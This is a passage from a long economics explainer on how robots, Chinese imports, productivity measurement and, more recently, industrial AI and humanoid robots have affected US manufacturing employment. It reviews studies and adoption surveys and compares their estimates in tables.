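Acemoglu and Restrepo extended their estimates to 2014. The local effect on employment shrank from −0.39 to −0.25 percentage points, while the effect on wages grew from −0.77 to −1.13 percent. They suggest that wages in the affected places kept falling, and that this brought back some of the lost jobs.

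Studies that leave out the 1990s find a larger change. In *The Evolving Impact of Robots on Jobs*, Chung and Lee (2023) looked at the same 722 zones in five-year intervals between 2005 and 2016. Robots reduced employment in the earlier intervals and raised it in the later ones, and wages changed similarly. ITIF, a Washington think tank, used the later estimates for the title of its 2023 summary, *Each industrial robot installed in recent years created between 13 and 16 jobs*.

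Altindag and colleagues found much the same pattern. Early job losses in exposed zones gave way to later gains, so employment did not fall between 2004 and 2016 as a whole. They mainly studied federal disability insurance, and found that one more robot per thousand workers reduced applications by about 8 per 100,000 working-age residents. Applications fell most among people aged 55 to 64, whose employment rose. For the earlier period, by contrast, Acemoglu and Restrepo had found that more people in exposed places claimed retirement and disability benefits.

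Robots may have become less harmful as firms and workers adjusted to them, which is how ITIF interprets the results. But the timing suggests another explanation, the recovery in car sales after American car makers cut production drastically in the recession of 2007 to 2009. Altindag and colleagues report that the car industry took 81 percent of new American robots between 2004 and 2016, so its recovery would have raised employment in the places with the most robots. Chung and Lee also trace the change mainly to the car industry.

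The size of the later estimates is another reason to doubt them. If a robot does the work of about three people, it would have to bring in a remarkable amount of new business to add 13 to 16 jobs. Altindag and colleagues show that their finding on disability applications holds after controlling for the car industry's ups and downs, which makes that finding more secure, but it is only indirect evidence about employment. The local losses between 1990 and 2007 are still well supported, but there is no good basis for assuming that each robot installed since then has eliminated the same number of jobs.

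### Results from other countries

Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels (2018) used the same robot data to compare industries across countries, rather than places within one country. They found that robots raised productivity and wages and did not reduce total employment, though the share of low-skilled workers fell. Their method can detect a change in the mix of workers within an industry, but it is less suited to finding job losses at the shops and construction firms around a factory, and those losses make up most of the American estimate.

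Germany is a closer comparison because research there also covers local labour markets. *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues, 2021) found that robots displaced factory jobs but that new service jobs fully offset the losses. Workers already at a plant tended to stay and take on new tasks. The harm fell mainly on young people entering the labour force, who found fewer openings.

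In the United States, local services lost jobs as well. Germany may have differed partly because factory workers who kept their jobs also kept spending money nearby. The German result shows that factories can automate without reducing total employment in the surrounding area, so the American estimate is a poor guide to the effects of robots elsewhere.

### Growing firms and shrinking industries

Studies of individual firms often seem to contradict the local results, because firms that buy robots usually hire more people afterwards. The clearest recent evidence is from the Netherlands. *Robots and Workers* (Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen, 2025) linked Dutch firms' robot imports to tax records for 2009 to 2020. Compared with similar firms, those that adopted robots had about 15 percent more output and 4 percent more employees. The wage share of their value added fell by about 5 percentage points.

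Earlier studies of France (Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo, 2020) and Spain (Koch, Manuylov and Smolka, 2021) reported gains of a similar size for firms that adopted robots. Both found that competing firms shrank.

Firms that adopt robots can add jobs even as their industry loses them. Suppose two plants each employ 100 people and make 1,000 parts a week. One installs robots, needs 20 percent less labour per part and lowers its price. Its orders rise to 1,500 parts, so it now employs 120 people. Total orders rise by only 10 percent, to 2,200 parts, so the rival's orders fall to 700 and its workforce to 70. Together, the two plants now employ 190 people, down from 200.

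If the plants are in different towns, one town gains jobs and the other loses more. The method in *Robots and Jobs* can capture both changes because it assigns exposure by industry. Two towns with the same mix of industries have the same exposure, even if only one has robots. The study then measures the average change across both towns, along with any further losses in local services.

Comparisons between firms can also exaggerate how much robots increase employment at the firms that adopt them. Firms that buy robots tend to be more productive already, and some would have grown anyway. The comparison can also count competitors' losses as part of the adopters' gains. If an adopter's employment grows by 20 percent while its rival's shrinks by 30 percent, the gap is 50 percentage points, but 30 of those points are the rival's losses. In *Robots and Work*, Adrianto, Ben-Ner and Urtasun (2025)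 studied American plants from 2010 to 2022 and found that employment rose by about 15 percent in plants that adopted robots relative to plants in the same industry and labour market that did not. But the plants without robots lost jobs, which the study attributes partly to competition from adopters, so part of the 15 percent is work that moved from one plant to another.

Some firm-level research has found more positive effects. Aghion and colleagues (2021) found that investment in industrial equipment raised employment in France, even among unskilled production workers. Their measure includes many machines that don't automate anything, so the results aren't direct evidence about robots.

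Workers whose tasks are automated can lose out even when their firm grows. In the Dutch study, hourly wages after adoption were about 5.4 percent lower for routine blue-collar workers and about 3.4 percent higher for workers whose tasks the robots did not take over. Much of this gap existed before adoption, because the firms that adopted robots already employed people with higher earning potential in the jobs that robots can't do. When the researchers followed the same individuals over time, the effects shrank to a 1 percent loss for the first group and a 1.5 percent gain for the second.

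### Why so few American plants have robots

American factories had 255 robots per 10,000 industrial workers in 2020. Large plants have most of them, so the average makes robots seem more widespread than they are. The Census Bureau's Annual Business Survey for 2019 found that only a few percent of American firms used robots, most often large ones. The bureau has also begun to ask individual factories about robots in its Annual Survey of Manufactures. Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues have used the answers to study which plants have robots and where those plants are, according to Markle's *What ‘Robot Hubs’ Mean for the Future of US Manufacturing*. Such data will let researchers measure adoption directly instead of inferring it from an area's industries.

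MIT manufacturing researchers Suzanne Berger and Benjamin Armstrong called this "the puzzle of the missing robots" in a 2022 paper. One reason is that many smaller plants make varied parts in small batches, which makes a robot harder to justify. Berger's team visited such plants and found that new technology mostly arrived gradually and seldom led to major layoffs, according to a summary by Helper, Reynolds and colleagues (2021).

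Armstrong considers the lack of digital skills the biggest obstacle by far. Only 18.6 percent of new production jobs in manufacturing require them, he told MIT Sloan, so few plants are hiring the people needed to set up and repair robots. Software has made programming easier, but an industry representative in Cyprus Mail's *The robot apocalypse is hard to find in America’s small and mid-sized factories* (2021) said there were "not nearly enough people to do that work". Small and medium-sized manufacturers employ 43 percent of manufacturing workers, so this shortage limits how far robots can spread.

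Wages also affect robot adoption, as the cost comparison in the task model would suggest. *Minimum Wages and the Rise of the Robots* (2026), a Census Bureau working paper, links factories' robot imports from 1992 to 2021 to other records and compares similar firms on either side of state borders. A 10 percent increase in the minimum wage raised robot adoption by about 8 percent relative to its average. Since adoption is rare, the absolute change is small. If 5 plants in 100 would otherwise have adopted robots, the increase would bring the number to 5.4.

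*Disparities in robot adoption among U.S. manufacturers*, a survey of 428 factories, found that early adopters were mainly large car plants but that small and medium-sized manufacturers had begun to buy robots too. Firms installed 38,000 industrial robots in the United States in 2025, 11 percent more than the year before, according to *US Robot Industry Returns to Double Digit Growth* (2026). By comparison, the total stock grew by about 120,000 between 1993 and 2007, although many new robots now replace old ones.

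Robot use has still grown much more slowly than some forecasts predicted. In 2020, Acemoglu and Restrepo considered a consultancy's scenario in which the United States would add 5.25 robots per thousand workers between 2015 and 2025. They estimated that this would lower the employment-to-population ratio by about 1 percentage point. The actual increase between 2014 and 2020 was roughly one robot per thousand workers across the whole workforce. Acemoglu and Restrepo cautioned that the effects per robot might change once robots became common. Most of the evidence comes from car plants, which differ greatly from the small workshops where robots are now being introduced.

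## How much of the fall in factory jobs automation explains

American factories lost about 0.7 million jobs between 1989 and 2000 and another 3.4 million by 2007, according to Susan Houseman's *Understanding the Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Employment* (2018). Acemoglu and Restrepo's national estimate implies that robots eliminated about 400,000 jobs between 1990 and 2007, many of them outside factories. Robots can therefore explain at most about a tenth of the fall in factory employment in those years. But robots are only one kind of automation, and people who blame automation for most of the lost jobs usually rely on productivity figures, which reflect every kind of machine and software.

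Besides automation, the main explanations for the decline are imports (especially from China), weak growth in demand for goods, and outsourcing to firms that statisticians count in other sectors. Some fit one part of the decline better than another. From 1960 to 2000, manufacturing's share of employment fell while the number of factory workers stayed around 17 million, according to a researcher's talk at the Cleveland Fed (2026). That number fell sharply only after 2000. A gradual shift in spending toward services could explain the falling share without explaining the sudden loss of jobs.

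### The argument from productivity

Employment equals output divided by output per worker, so its growth rate is roughly the growth rate of output minus that of output per worker. If output grows equally fast in two sectors, but output per worker grows 2 percentage points a year faster in one, employment in that sector grows 2 points a year more slowly.

The published figures suggest that factory employment lagged mainly because productivity grew faster in manufacturing than in the rest of the private sector. Between 1979 and 2000, manufacturing output, adjusted for inflation, grew 97 percent as fast as output in the private sector as a whole. Houseman calculates that from 1977 to 2016 factory employment grew about 2.5 percentage points a year more slowly than private employment. Faster productivity growth accounts for 85 percent of that gap and slower output growth for the other 15 percent.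 Many economists and journalists concluded from figures like these that machines had replaced factory workers much as they had replaced farm workers.

The arithmetic alone doesn't justify this conclusion, because the productivity effect could have offset the losses. Lawrence (2017), in *Recent Manufacturing Employment Growth*, argues that demand did not respond strongly enough for that to happen. He attributes manufacturing's falling share of employment over many decades, in the United States and other industrial economies, mainly to this weak response combined with fast productivity growth. Bessen's history of cotton cloth describes the same mechanism in a single industry.

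International data support Lawrence on the long decline. Between 1980 and 2012, manufacturing's share of employment fell by 30 to 65 percent in the seven rich countries that Handley lists. The seven include Germany and Japan, which exported far more manufactured goods than they imported, so America's trade deficit can't be the general explanation.

Weak demand is a less convincing explanation for the fall in factory jobs after 2000. Houseman notes that Americans' inflation-adjusted consumption of manufactured goods grew more slowly than their consumption of services before 2000 but faster afterwards. Americans were buying more goods, while US factories produced little more than before.

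### How computers distort the figures

Houseman's main objection is that output in most of manufacturing grew more slowly than the published totals for the sector. The growth came largely from computers and electronic products, which account for only about 13 percent of manufacturing value added.

Government statisticians adjust prices for improvements in quality. If buyers will pay 15 percent more for a new computer because it is faster and has more memory, 100 new computers count as 115 old ones. Computers and chips improved so quickly that the industry's measured output rose by 19,257 percent between 1977 and 2016. Output rose by 45 percent in the rest of manufacturing and by 169 percent in the private sector excluding the computer industry. Houseman accepts that the adjustment is correct in principle. But a better computer doesn't necessarily take fewer people to build, and production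 of these goods was moving to Asia in the same period.

Without the computer industry, productivity accounts for 39 percent of the gap in employment growth instead of 85 percent, and slow output growth accounts for the other 61 percent. Martin Baily and Barry Bosworth (2014), using earlier data for 1987 to 2011, found that productivity in the rest of manufacturing grew no faster than in the private sector, which would mean that productivity explains none of the gap. Houseman thinks later revisions to the data explain some of the difference between the two findings. Both findings suggest that explaining the gap requires explaining weak output, which grew by only about 0.2 percent a year outside the computer industry between 2000 and 2016.

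This accounting can go wrong, as it did in a widely cited report from Ball State University (Hicks and Devaraj, 2017) that applied it to each industry and attributed most of the lost jobs to productivity. For computers and electronics, the report concluded that productivity growth had removed the need for 3.9 million jobs between 2000 and 2010, more than five times as many as the industry lost.

The car industry has the same problem to a lesser degree. Between 2000 and 2007, the number of vehicles built in the United States fell by nearly 5 percent a year, while the industry's measured output grew by about 3.5 percent a year. Better cars explain part of the difference, and the movement of some assembly and parts production abroad may also explain part of it. Car makers had more robots than any other industry, so automation probably did displace some of their workers, but the productivity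 figures can't show how many.

### Productivity growth without new machines

Imports can raise output per worker even if no factory buys a machine. Suppose one plant employs 100 people who each add $100,000 of value a year, and another employs 100 people who each add $200,000. The average is $150,000. If imports force the first plant to close, the average rises to $200,000, a gain of one third, although nothing has changed at the surviving plant. The accounting would attribute part of the job loss to productivity growth.

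Something similar happened in wooden furniture. Making bedroom and dining room furniture takes much skilled handwork and is difficult to automate. Between 1997 and 2007, as imports from China and other Asian countries surged, most of the large American plants closed and the industry's employment fell by half. Thomas Holmes (2011) studied two very large plants that had survived. One applied the finish by machine and made furniture that customers assembled themselves. The other still counted as a wooden furniture plant but imported all its wooden furniture from China.

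Replacing employees with agency staff, who aren't counted in manufacturing, also raises measured output per worker. Factories took on about a million more agency workers between 1989 and 2000, by the estimate Houseman cites. Counting them would turn a 4 percent fall in factory employment over that period into a 1.3 percent rise. Giuseppe Berlingieri (2014) attributes a quarter of manufacturing's employment decline between 1948 and 2002 to domestic outsourcing of all kinds. Houseman thinks such outsourcing played only a small part in the much larger losses after 2000.

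### Job losses from Chinese imports

In *The China Syndrome* (2013), David Autor, David Dorn and Gordon Hanson compared commuting zones between 1990 and 2007, much as Acemoglu and Restrepo later did for robots. They measured the growth in each zone's exposure to Chinese imports by assigning it a share of each industry's import growth equal to its share of the industry's American workers, then dividing the total by the number of workers in the zone. If furniture imports rise by $10 billion, for example, a zone with 1 percent of the country's furniture workers gets $100 million, or $2,000 per worker if it has 50,000 workers in all.

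American imports may also rise because American demand is strong, which would hide some of the harm. Autor and colleagues therefore used Chinese sales to eight other rich countries to predict each industry's import growth. They found that an extra $1,000 of imports per worker lowered the share of working-age people with factory jobs by about 0.6 percentage points. By that estimate, the share in the furniture zone would fall by 1.2 points.

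Their cautious national estimate includes only about half of the growth in imports, the part they attribute to changes in China. On that basis, Chinese competition eliminated about 1.5 million factory jobs and explains a quarter of the fall in factory jobs relative to the working-age population. Because that population was growing, 1.5 million is more than a quarter of the number of factory jobs lost.

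Handley warns that these results, like the local robot estimates, can't directly give a national total. Using census records of individual firms, he and his co-authors also found that about 40 percent of the relative loss of factory jobs came from plants that stayed open but switched their main activity to services such as design, research or wholesale trade. Such a switch removes all of a plant's jobs from the manufacturing count, so the number of people who lost their jobs may be smaller than the fall in factory employment.

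Acemoglu, Autor, Dorn, Hanson and Brendan Price (2016) compared manufacturing industries instead of places. They estimated that if competition from China had not grown after 1999, factories would have lost 560,000 fewer jobs between 1999 and 2011, about a tenth of the jobs they lost. Including losses at manufacturers that supplied the affected industries raises the estimate to 985,000 factory jobs. Adding suppliers in the rest of the economy brings it to about 2 million jobs, and adding local effects, such as lower spending by people out of work, brings it to 2.4 million. More than half of those 2.4 million jobs were outside manufacturing, although people sometimes quote the figure as the number of factory jobs lost to China.

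Until 2000, US tariffs on Chinese goods were low but could have risen sharply if Congress had not renewed them. Congress then made the low rates permanent. Houseman cites research showing that employment fell more in the industries most affected by this decision. Industries in Europe, where trade policy did not change, had no similar losses. Automation is very unlikely to explain this pattern, because it would have had to affect the same industries at the same time, and only in the United States.

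Estimates limited to China leave out other ways trade affects employment. A strong dollar makes all imports cheaper and American exports more expensive, and Douglas Campbell (2017) estimates that it reduced factory employment by 1.5 million jobs between 1995 and 2008. Christoph Boehm and colleagues (2015) attribute 13 percent of the fall in factory employment between 1993 and 2011 to multinational companies that began to buy or make parts abroad. The Information Technology & Innovation Foundation (ITIF, 2017) attributes at least half of the factory jobs lost since 2000 to weak American competitiveness in trade. That share is larger than the China studies find, but it covers a broader cause.

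### Robots compared with imports

The import study's figure of 1.5 million does not account for gains in other places, so it is best compared with the local robot estimate of about six jobs lost per robot. That estimate implies a loss of about 720,000 jobs, a little over a third of them (about 250,000) in factories. By this rough calculation, Chinese imports eliminated about six times as many factory jobs as robots did between 1990 and 2007.

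Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2015) compared places exposed to Chinese imports with places where many people did routine work, which is easier to automate with computers and other equipment. Employment fell in the places exposed to imports, but those with more routine work had no net fall between 1980 and 2007, although their mix of occupations changed. Within manufacturing, the effects of automation were strongest in the 1980s and had greatly diminished by the 2000s, when most of the job losses occurred. The study measures exposure to automation rather than adoption, so it could miss plants that automated without having much routine work.

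Acemoglu and colleagues (2014) studied investment in information technology and found that, outside the computer industry, it had little lasting connection with productivity growth. Where IT-intensive industries did raise productivity quickly, their output fell and their employment fell even faster. Automation should reduce costs and help an industry sell more, so Houseman interprets the falling output as a sign that import competition eliminated the most labour-intensive production. The evidence isn't conclusive, because an industry can automate and still lose sales if import prices fall faster than its own.

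### Why trade and technology are hard to separate

Some job losses have more than one cause. An engineer who once took drawings to a nearby supplier can now email a design to a factory in Asia. If the American supplier then closes, its workers have lost their jobs to imports, but email made those imports practical. Import competition can also lead to automation. A manufacturer facing Chinese competition may buy machines because it can't survive with its old labour costs. An import study would count the resulting job losses as an effect of trade, while the plant's managers would probably attribute them to automation.

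Teresa Fort, Justin Pierce and Peter Schott (2018) found support for both automation and trade as explanations in census records of firms and plants, but concluded that the overall contribution of each is difficult to estimate. Plants' computer purchases rose along with imports and, as Handley notes in his summary of their work, with the share of manufacturers that import. Manufacturing firms generally stayed in business but closed plants and moved toward services, a change that cheaper computing and cheaper foreign production both encouraged.

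Kerwin Charles, Erik Hurst and Mariel Schwartz (2018) mostly studied how the decline affected workers and did not try to divide it between causes. They predicted the loss of factory jobs in each area from its industries and the national trends in those industries. Imports and automation both affect the national trends, so the prediction combines their effects. They also found that factories had come to use more capital and a more educated workforce. This could mean that plants had automated, or that simpler production had moved abroad and the more capital-intensive work had stayed.

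Separate estimates for each cause need not add up to the total number of jobs lost. If a plant cut jobs only because it faced both import competition and a new machine, removing either cause would have saved those jobs, so a sound study of imports and a sound study of automation could both count them.

### Fewer people starting factory jobs

Dicandia (2026), in the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland commentary *Trends in Manufacturing in the United States*, finds that manufacturing's share of employment fell mainly because fewer workers entered the sector. In Marketplace's *Where did all the manufacturing workers go?* (2024), the economist Matt Notowidigdo says he thinks the larger adjustment has been among people starting their working lives, who can see what has happened to factories and plan for college instead.

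Automation, imports and changing preferences can all reduce entry, so low entry is weak evidence for any one of them. But Dicandia also finds that manufacturing's historical wage premium, the extra pay for working in a factory, has shrunk. This suggests that employers' demand for factory workers weakened too, because if people had only become less willing to take factory jobs, employers would have had to raise relative pay to attract them.

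The Manufacturers Alliance, a trade association, attributes the loss of many entry-level jobs to automation and redesigned production processes. Between 2014 and 2024, the number of production helpers fell by 53 percent, or 140,000 jobs, and the number of hand packers fell by 18 percent, or 32,000. Total factory employment rose over the decade, so a general decline in manufacturing can't explain these losses. Automation could well explain them, but counts by occupation don't show whether a machine took over the work or a plant gave it to people with another job title. The loss of entry-level jobs is consistent with what Dauth and colleagues found in Germany, where robots mostly harmed young people who had not yet found a factory job.

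### What slow productivity growth implies

Even so-so automation raises output per worker when it displaces people, so automation that displaced many workers across manufacturing should be visible in the productivity figures.

Productivity growth has slowed, as Dicandia confirms. It fell from 3 to 4 percent a year between 1989 and 2000 to 1.7 percent between 2007 and 2014, according to The American Interest (2018). Lawrence attributes the earlier decline in factory jobs mainly to productivity growth, but finds that after 2010 slower productivity growth accompanied better factory employment.

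Automation can eliminate factory jobs even when output per worker grows slowly. If sales are flat, a 1.7 percent annual rise in output per worker removes about 1.7 percent of jobs, or more than 200,000 a year at the current level of employment. Factories have lost roughly that many in total since 2023, so automation could easily have contributed. But such slow growth in output per worker makes it hard to argue that factory automation has accelerated.

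Part of the productivity slowdown may be due to measurement. Quality-adjusted computer prices have fallen more slowly since the recession of 2007 to 2009, and Houseman reports that this reduced measured growth in manufacturing as a whole. Lawrence disputes the view that productivity is still growing fast but going unmeasured. Anyone who discounts the earlier productivity boom because of computers should also be cautious about what they infer from its end.

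In November 2026 the Federal Reserve lowered its estimate of growth in factory production since January 2025 from 4 percent to 2.6 percent (Chinn 2026, *Manufacturing Triumph Not So Triumphant*). If employment was flat over that period, output per worker rose by about 1.5 percent a year. Tariffs affected production and hiring in those months, so even a faster rise would not have been clear evidence of automation.

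### The estimates side by side

Adding up the rows below would count many jobs twice. A strong dollar increased imports from China, for instance, so Campbell's 1.5 million jobs and the 1.5 million in *The China Syndrome* overlap. The rows also cover different periods, and some count only factory jobs while others include the rest of the economy. The losses that the trade estimates leave unexplained cannot all be attributed to automation, because they also reflect weak demand, other kinds of trade and errors in the estimates. The productivity row describes a gap in growth rates and does not identify a cause.

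| Possible cause | Estimate | Period | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots (Acemoglu and Restrepo) | 400,000 jobs, inside and outside factories | 1990–2007 | Comparison of commuting zones, with a model for the national total |
| Chinese imports (Autor, Dorn and Hanson) | 1.5 million factory jobs | 1990–2007 | Comparison of commuting zones |
| Chinese imports (Acemoglu and colleagues, 2016) | 560,000 factory jobs directly, 985,000 with suppliers; 2.0 to 2.4 million jobs in the whole economy | 1999–2011 | Comparison of industries, with supply links and local effects |
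| Strong dollar (Campbell) | 1.5 million factory jobs | 1995–2008 | Estimated response to exchange rates |
| Foreign parts at multinationals (Boehm and colleagues) | 13% of the fall in factory jobs | 1993–2011 | Model fitted to data on plants |
| Domestic outsourcing (Berlingieri) | 25% of manufacturing's employment decline | 1948–2002 | Estimate of work moved to other sectors |
| Faster productivity growth, from any source (Houseman) | 85% of the gap with private employment growth, or 39% without computers | 1977–2016 | Accounting identity |
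| Weak demand combined with fast productivity growth (Lawrence) | Main reason for the falling employment share; no job count | Several decades before 2010 | Analysis of productivity and spending |

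## What AI adds to factory automation

Most of the robots and computers that factories installed in those years followed fixed instructions. AI systems learn from examples, so a factory can use them where parts, machines or orders vary. The main uses are inspecting products, predicting breakdowns, planning production and controlling robots that handle varied parts. Each automates part of someone's job, though not always a production worker's.

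### What AI does in a plant

In visual inspection, a camera photographs each part, and a model trained on pictures of good and defective parts estimates how likely the part is to be defective. Suppose inspectors look at 10,000 parts a day, of which 100 are defective. A system that catches 95 of the defective parts and wrongly flags 2 percent of the good ones leaves people 293 parts to check, but lets five defective parts through. A stricter setting would catch more defects but also flag more good parts. The system replaces most of the looking in an inspector's job, but people still judge the flagged parts and find out what caused the defects.

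A plant can predict failures by fitting its machines with sensors for vibration, temperature or electric current. A model compares the readings with those that came before earlier breakdowns, so a technician can replace a worn bearing before it seizes. This saves some inspections and some routine replacement of parts that still work, but the technician still does the repair. Much of the benefit comes from fewer stoppages, so it can raise output while displacing few people.

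Scheduling software assigns orders to machines and revises the plan when a machine stops or an urgent order arrives. Ordinary software can do this with fixed rules. AI adds forecasts, learned from past data, of what customers will order and how long each job will take. The software replaces part of the work of production planners, who are office staff.

A plant with fixed-program robots has to pay for fixtures that hold every part in the same position, or for someone to load the parts. With cameras and a learned model, a robot can find a part in a bin, choose where to grip it and try again if it slips. Machine tenders and material handlers do this work, including those who feed robot cells. Robot control is therefore the use of AI most likely to displace production workers.

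### How many manufacturers use AI

Every two weeks the Census Bureau asks a sample of businesses whether they have recently used AI in any business function. The rates below come from the bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026) and, for the autumn, from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*. The manufacturing rate comes from Kronenberg's *AI Adoption in US Manufacturing Has Quadrupled Since 2023* (2026), a software company's analysis of the same survey.

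| Businesses | Share using AI | Survey date |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 39.7% | May 2026 |
| Finance and insurance | 33.9% | May 2026 |
| Health care and social assistance | 27.6% | September–October 2026 |
| All sectors | 24.6% | September–October 2026 |
| All sectors | 19.8% | May 2026 |
| Retail trade | about 14% | May 2026 |
| Manufacturing | 13.9% | February 2026 |

The manufacturing figure is the oldest in the table, and the current rate is probably higher. Manufacturing was roughly 4 points below last winter's national rate of about 18 percent, which is the fairest comparison. Goldschlag, an economist at the Economic Innovation Group, found that in November 2025 manufacturers expected their rate to rise by 5 to 6 points within six months. He notes that estimates for a single sector have standard errors of 1 to 3 points, so small differences between sectors mean little.

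Kronenberg claims that AI adoption has quadrupled, but he compares answers to two different survey questions. Until November 2025 the Census Bureau asked only about AI used to produce goods or services. When it broadened the question to include office functions, the national rate jumped from about 10 to about 17 percent.

These rates are a poor measure of AI on the production line. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that 52 percent of businesses with AI used it for sales and marketing, the most common use, while production, distribution and sourcing were among the least common. A manufacturer that drafts advertisements with a chatbot counts as an AI user even if its factory has no AI.

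A small workshop also counts as much as a large manufacturer in these rates. Across all sectors, 18 percent of firms used AI last winter, but those firms employed 32 percent of workers. Kronenberg puts the rate among large manufacturers at 28.8 percent.

Other surveys suggest faster growth. The New York Fed's *Regional Businesses Are Adopting AI Without Widespread Layoffs* finds that about half of manufacturers in the bank's region now use AI, up from 26 percent in 2025. A small share of each firm's workers tends to account for most of the use. The Federal Reserve's *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy, Accessible Data* (2026) finds that, among five large sectors, workers' use of generative AI, such as ChatGPT, grew fastest in manufacturing, though probably more in desk work than in production.

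### Early losses from industrial AI

The most detailed evidence on AI in American factories dates from 2021, before ChatGPT. For *The Rise of Industrial AI in America*, McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2025) worked with the Census Bureau to add questions about AI to a mandatory survey of factories. The questions covered six functions, including scheduling, quality control and maintenance, and technologies such as machine vision and AI-enabled robots. They analysed answers from about 28,500 plants, with an average of 170 employees.

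An estimated 22.8 percent of American plants used some AI, based on survey responses weighted to represent all plants. This is higher than the manufacturing rate in 2026, probably because the factory survey gave managers a list of specific uses. Most plants with AI used it for only part of their production. By comparison, Goldschlag reports that 12 percent of plants had robots in the same year. Asked what had prevented or delayed the use of AI, 43 percent of managers named cost and 28 percent said they had no use for it.

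McElheran and colleagues combined the answers into an index of AI use. A plant one standard deviation higher on the index (a typical difference between plants) had 1.3 percent lower productivity, measured as output relative to labour and capital. The comparison controls for size, industry, management practices and other software.

Plants that adopt AI may differ from others in ways the survey missed. To address this, McElheran and colleagues used an instrumental variable, as Acemoglu and Restrepo did for robots. The AI study's instrument was whether a plant's manager named a lack of AI expertise as an obstacle. Plants whose managers did not name it used slightly more AI. Using this instrument, they estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in AI use cut productivity by 44 percent. The coefficients also imply about 43 percent fewer employees and 50 percent more robots.

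These large effects apply to marginal adopters, the roughly 3 percent of plants that used AI more intensively only because they did not lack the expertise. The estimates are also fragile. Plants that reported no lack of expertise produced about 6 percent less per worker than the others, but scored only 0.08 standard deviations higher on AI use. The method attributes the whole productivity gap to that small difference in AI use, which multiplies the gap by twelve. Any productivity difference unrelated to AI would be multiplied too. The two groups could differ in other ways because a manager who has never considered AI has no reason to report a lack of AI expertise.

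McElheran and colleagues tested for this problem in plants where the instrument did not predict AI use, such as job shops, which make small, varied orders. They found no significant productivity gap there, which supports their method. Even so, the margin of error on the employment effect ranges from a loss of about 8 percent to a loss of 64 percent. The evidence that productivity fell early on is stronger than the evidence for how much it fell, because a comparison of the same firms in 2012 and 2017 also showed a loss, of about 2 percent.

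### Which factories recovered

The later gains were measured in a second sample of about 55,000 manufacturing firms. In that sample, one standard deviation more AI use in 2017 was associated with 0.8 percent more employment growth, 0.5 percent more revenue growth and 0.3 percent more growth in output per worker over the next four years. Employment in manufacturing as a whole fell by 1.5 percent over the same period.

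Young firms did best. The coefficients imply that AI reduced productivity between 2012 and 2017 only in firms older than about 13 years, and that the later advantage in revenue growth disappeared at a firm age of about 40 years. In the 2021 survey, the losses and job cuts were concentrated in plants at least 25 years old. Old plants that adopted AI dropped management routines that had worked well, such as reviewing performance figures with shop-floor employees and making sure everyone knew the production targets. McElheran and colleagues estimate that this explains about half of the productivity loss at old plants. Firms trying to enter new markets had smaller early losses.

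The study finds job cuts at plants surveyed in 2021 and growth among firms that already used AI in 2017 and were still in business four years later, so it does not follow the same plants from loss to recovery. Leaving out the firms that failed makes the later results look better. Some of the growth may also have come at competitors' expense, as it did for firms that adopted robots. The results therefore can't show whether industrial AI raised or lowered factory employment overall.

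### How physical AI could change the cost of a robot

Physical AI could reduce the cost of integration, which has limited the use of robots more than the price of the arm has. Suppose the arm costs $100,000 of the $400,000 robot cell in the earlier example, and the rest is integration and safety equipment. Halving the price of the arm would save the plant about $8,700 a year, compared with about $26,100 from halving the other costs.

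Reusing the robot could matter even more. In the earlier example, the cell lost money if the plant dropped the product after four years. If physical AI let the plant move the robot to a new product for $50,000, the cell would stay in use for all eight years, its yearly cost would fall to about $146,000, and the plant would save $34,000 a year. Small plants that make many different parts would benefit most.

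The saving in labour costs disappears if the robot needs too much help. A robot that handles one part a minute and fails once in a hundred attempts needs help every 100 minutes on average, so one person could look after several. If it fails once in five attempts, it needs help every five minutes.

Salvador (2026), in *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, reports that the California company Figure tested its humanoid robots on household tasks, such as folding towels, in 30 homes they had not been in before. The robots completed 56 percent of trials, compared with 9 percent for a model trained without Figure's data on human behaviour. The success rate could be higher in factories, where work varies less than in strangers' homes, but manufacturers can also tolerate far fewer failures on a production line.

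### Humanoid robots in 2026

The main argument for humanoid robots is that they can work in spaces designed for people, so plants need less rebuilding. Ben Armstrong of MIT, quoted in Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026), thinks a humanoid can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem", because simpler machines can do many repetitive jobs for less. General Motors is testing robots with arms and hands but no legs.

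BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, has gone further than most in trying humanoid robots. BMW says it successfully completed its first pilot there (Torka's *BMW Group to deploy humanoid robots in production in Germany*, a company announcement). The robots placed sheet-metal parts for welding, working ten hours at a time for nearly a year, according to BroBible's *BMW Doubles Down On Free Labor, Adding Humanoid Robots In Europe*. In 2026 BMW has been testing a Figure robot that moves components from containers into trolleys. Ulrich Wieland, a BMW logistics executive, said in August that the robots are "still slower than humans".

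Most other announcements are about tests or plans. The largest number of robots, reported in Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026), is a target for warehouses.

| Company | Task | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| BMW | Placing metal parts for welding; moving components into trolleys | First pilot completed; second task on trial in South Carolina |
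| Mercedes | Sorting and handling components | Testing Apptronik humanoids |
| Hyundai | Organising parts for assembly workers | Plans to use robots from its subsidiary Boston Dynamics |
| Tesla | Building its Optimus humanoid | Stopped making two car models in part of its California factory to free up space |
| GXO | Warehouse work | Up to 1,000 Apptronik humanoids over four years, if trials succeed |

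Even if GXO meets its target, it will add an average of 250 humanoids a year, compared with the 38,000 industrial robots that American firms installed in 2025. Humanoid shipments quadrupled in 2026, but most of the machines are in laboratories and showrooms (Sellers 2026, *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*). Shipments are therefore a poor guide to how much work the robots do.

Wieland did not quantify the difference in speed, and the reports on these trials give no hourly cost, so it isn't possible to calculate whether the robots are cheaper than workers. A humanoid that works at 60 percent of an operator's pace, for example, would have to cost less than $27 an hour to be cheaper than an operator who costs $45. If the robot costs $100,000 a year, including supervision and repairs, it costs $25 an hour when it works 4,000 hours a year but $50 an hour when it works 2,000. A slow robot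 may therefore pay for itself in a plant that runs two shifts, provided it can keep working through both.

### Filling vacancies or reducing hiring

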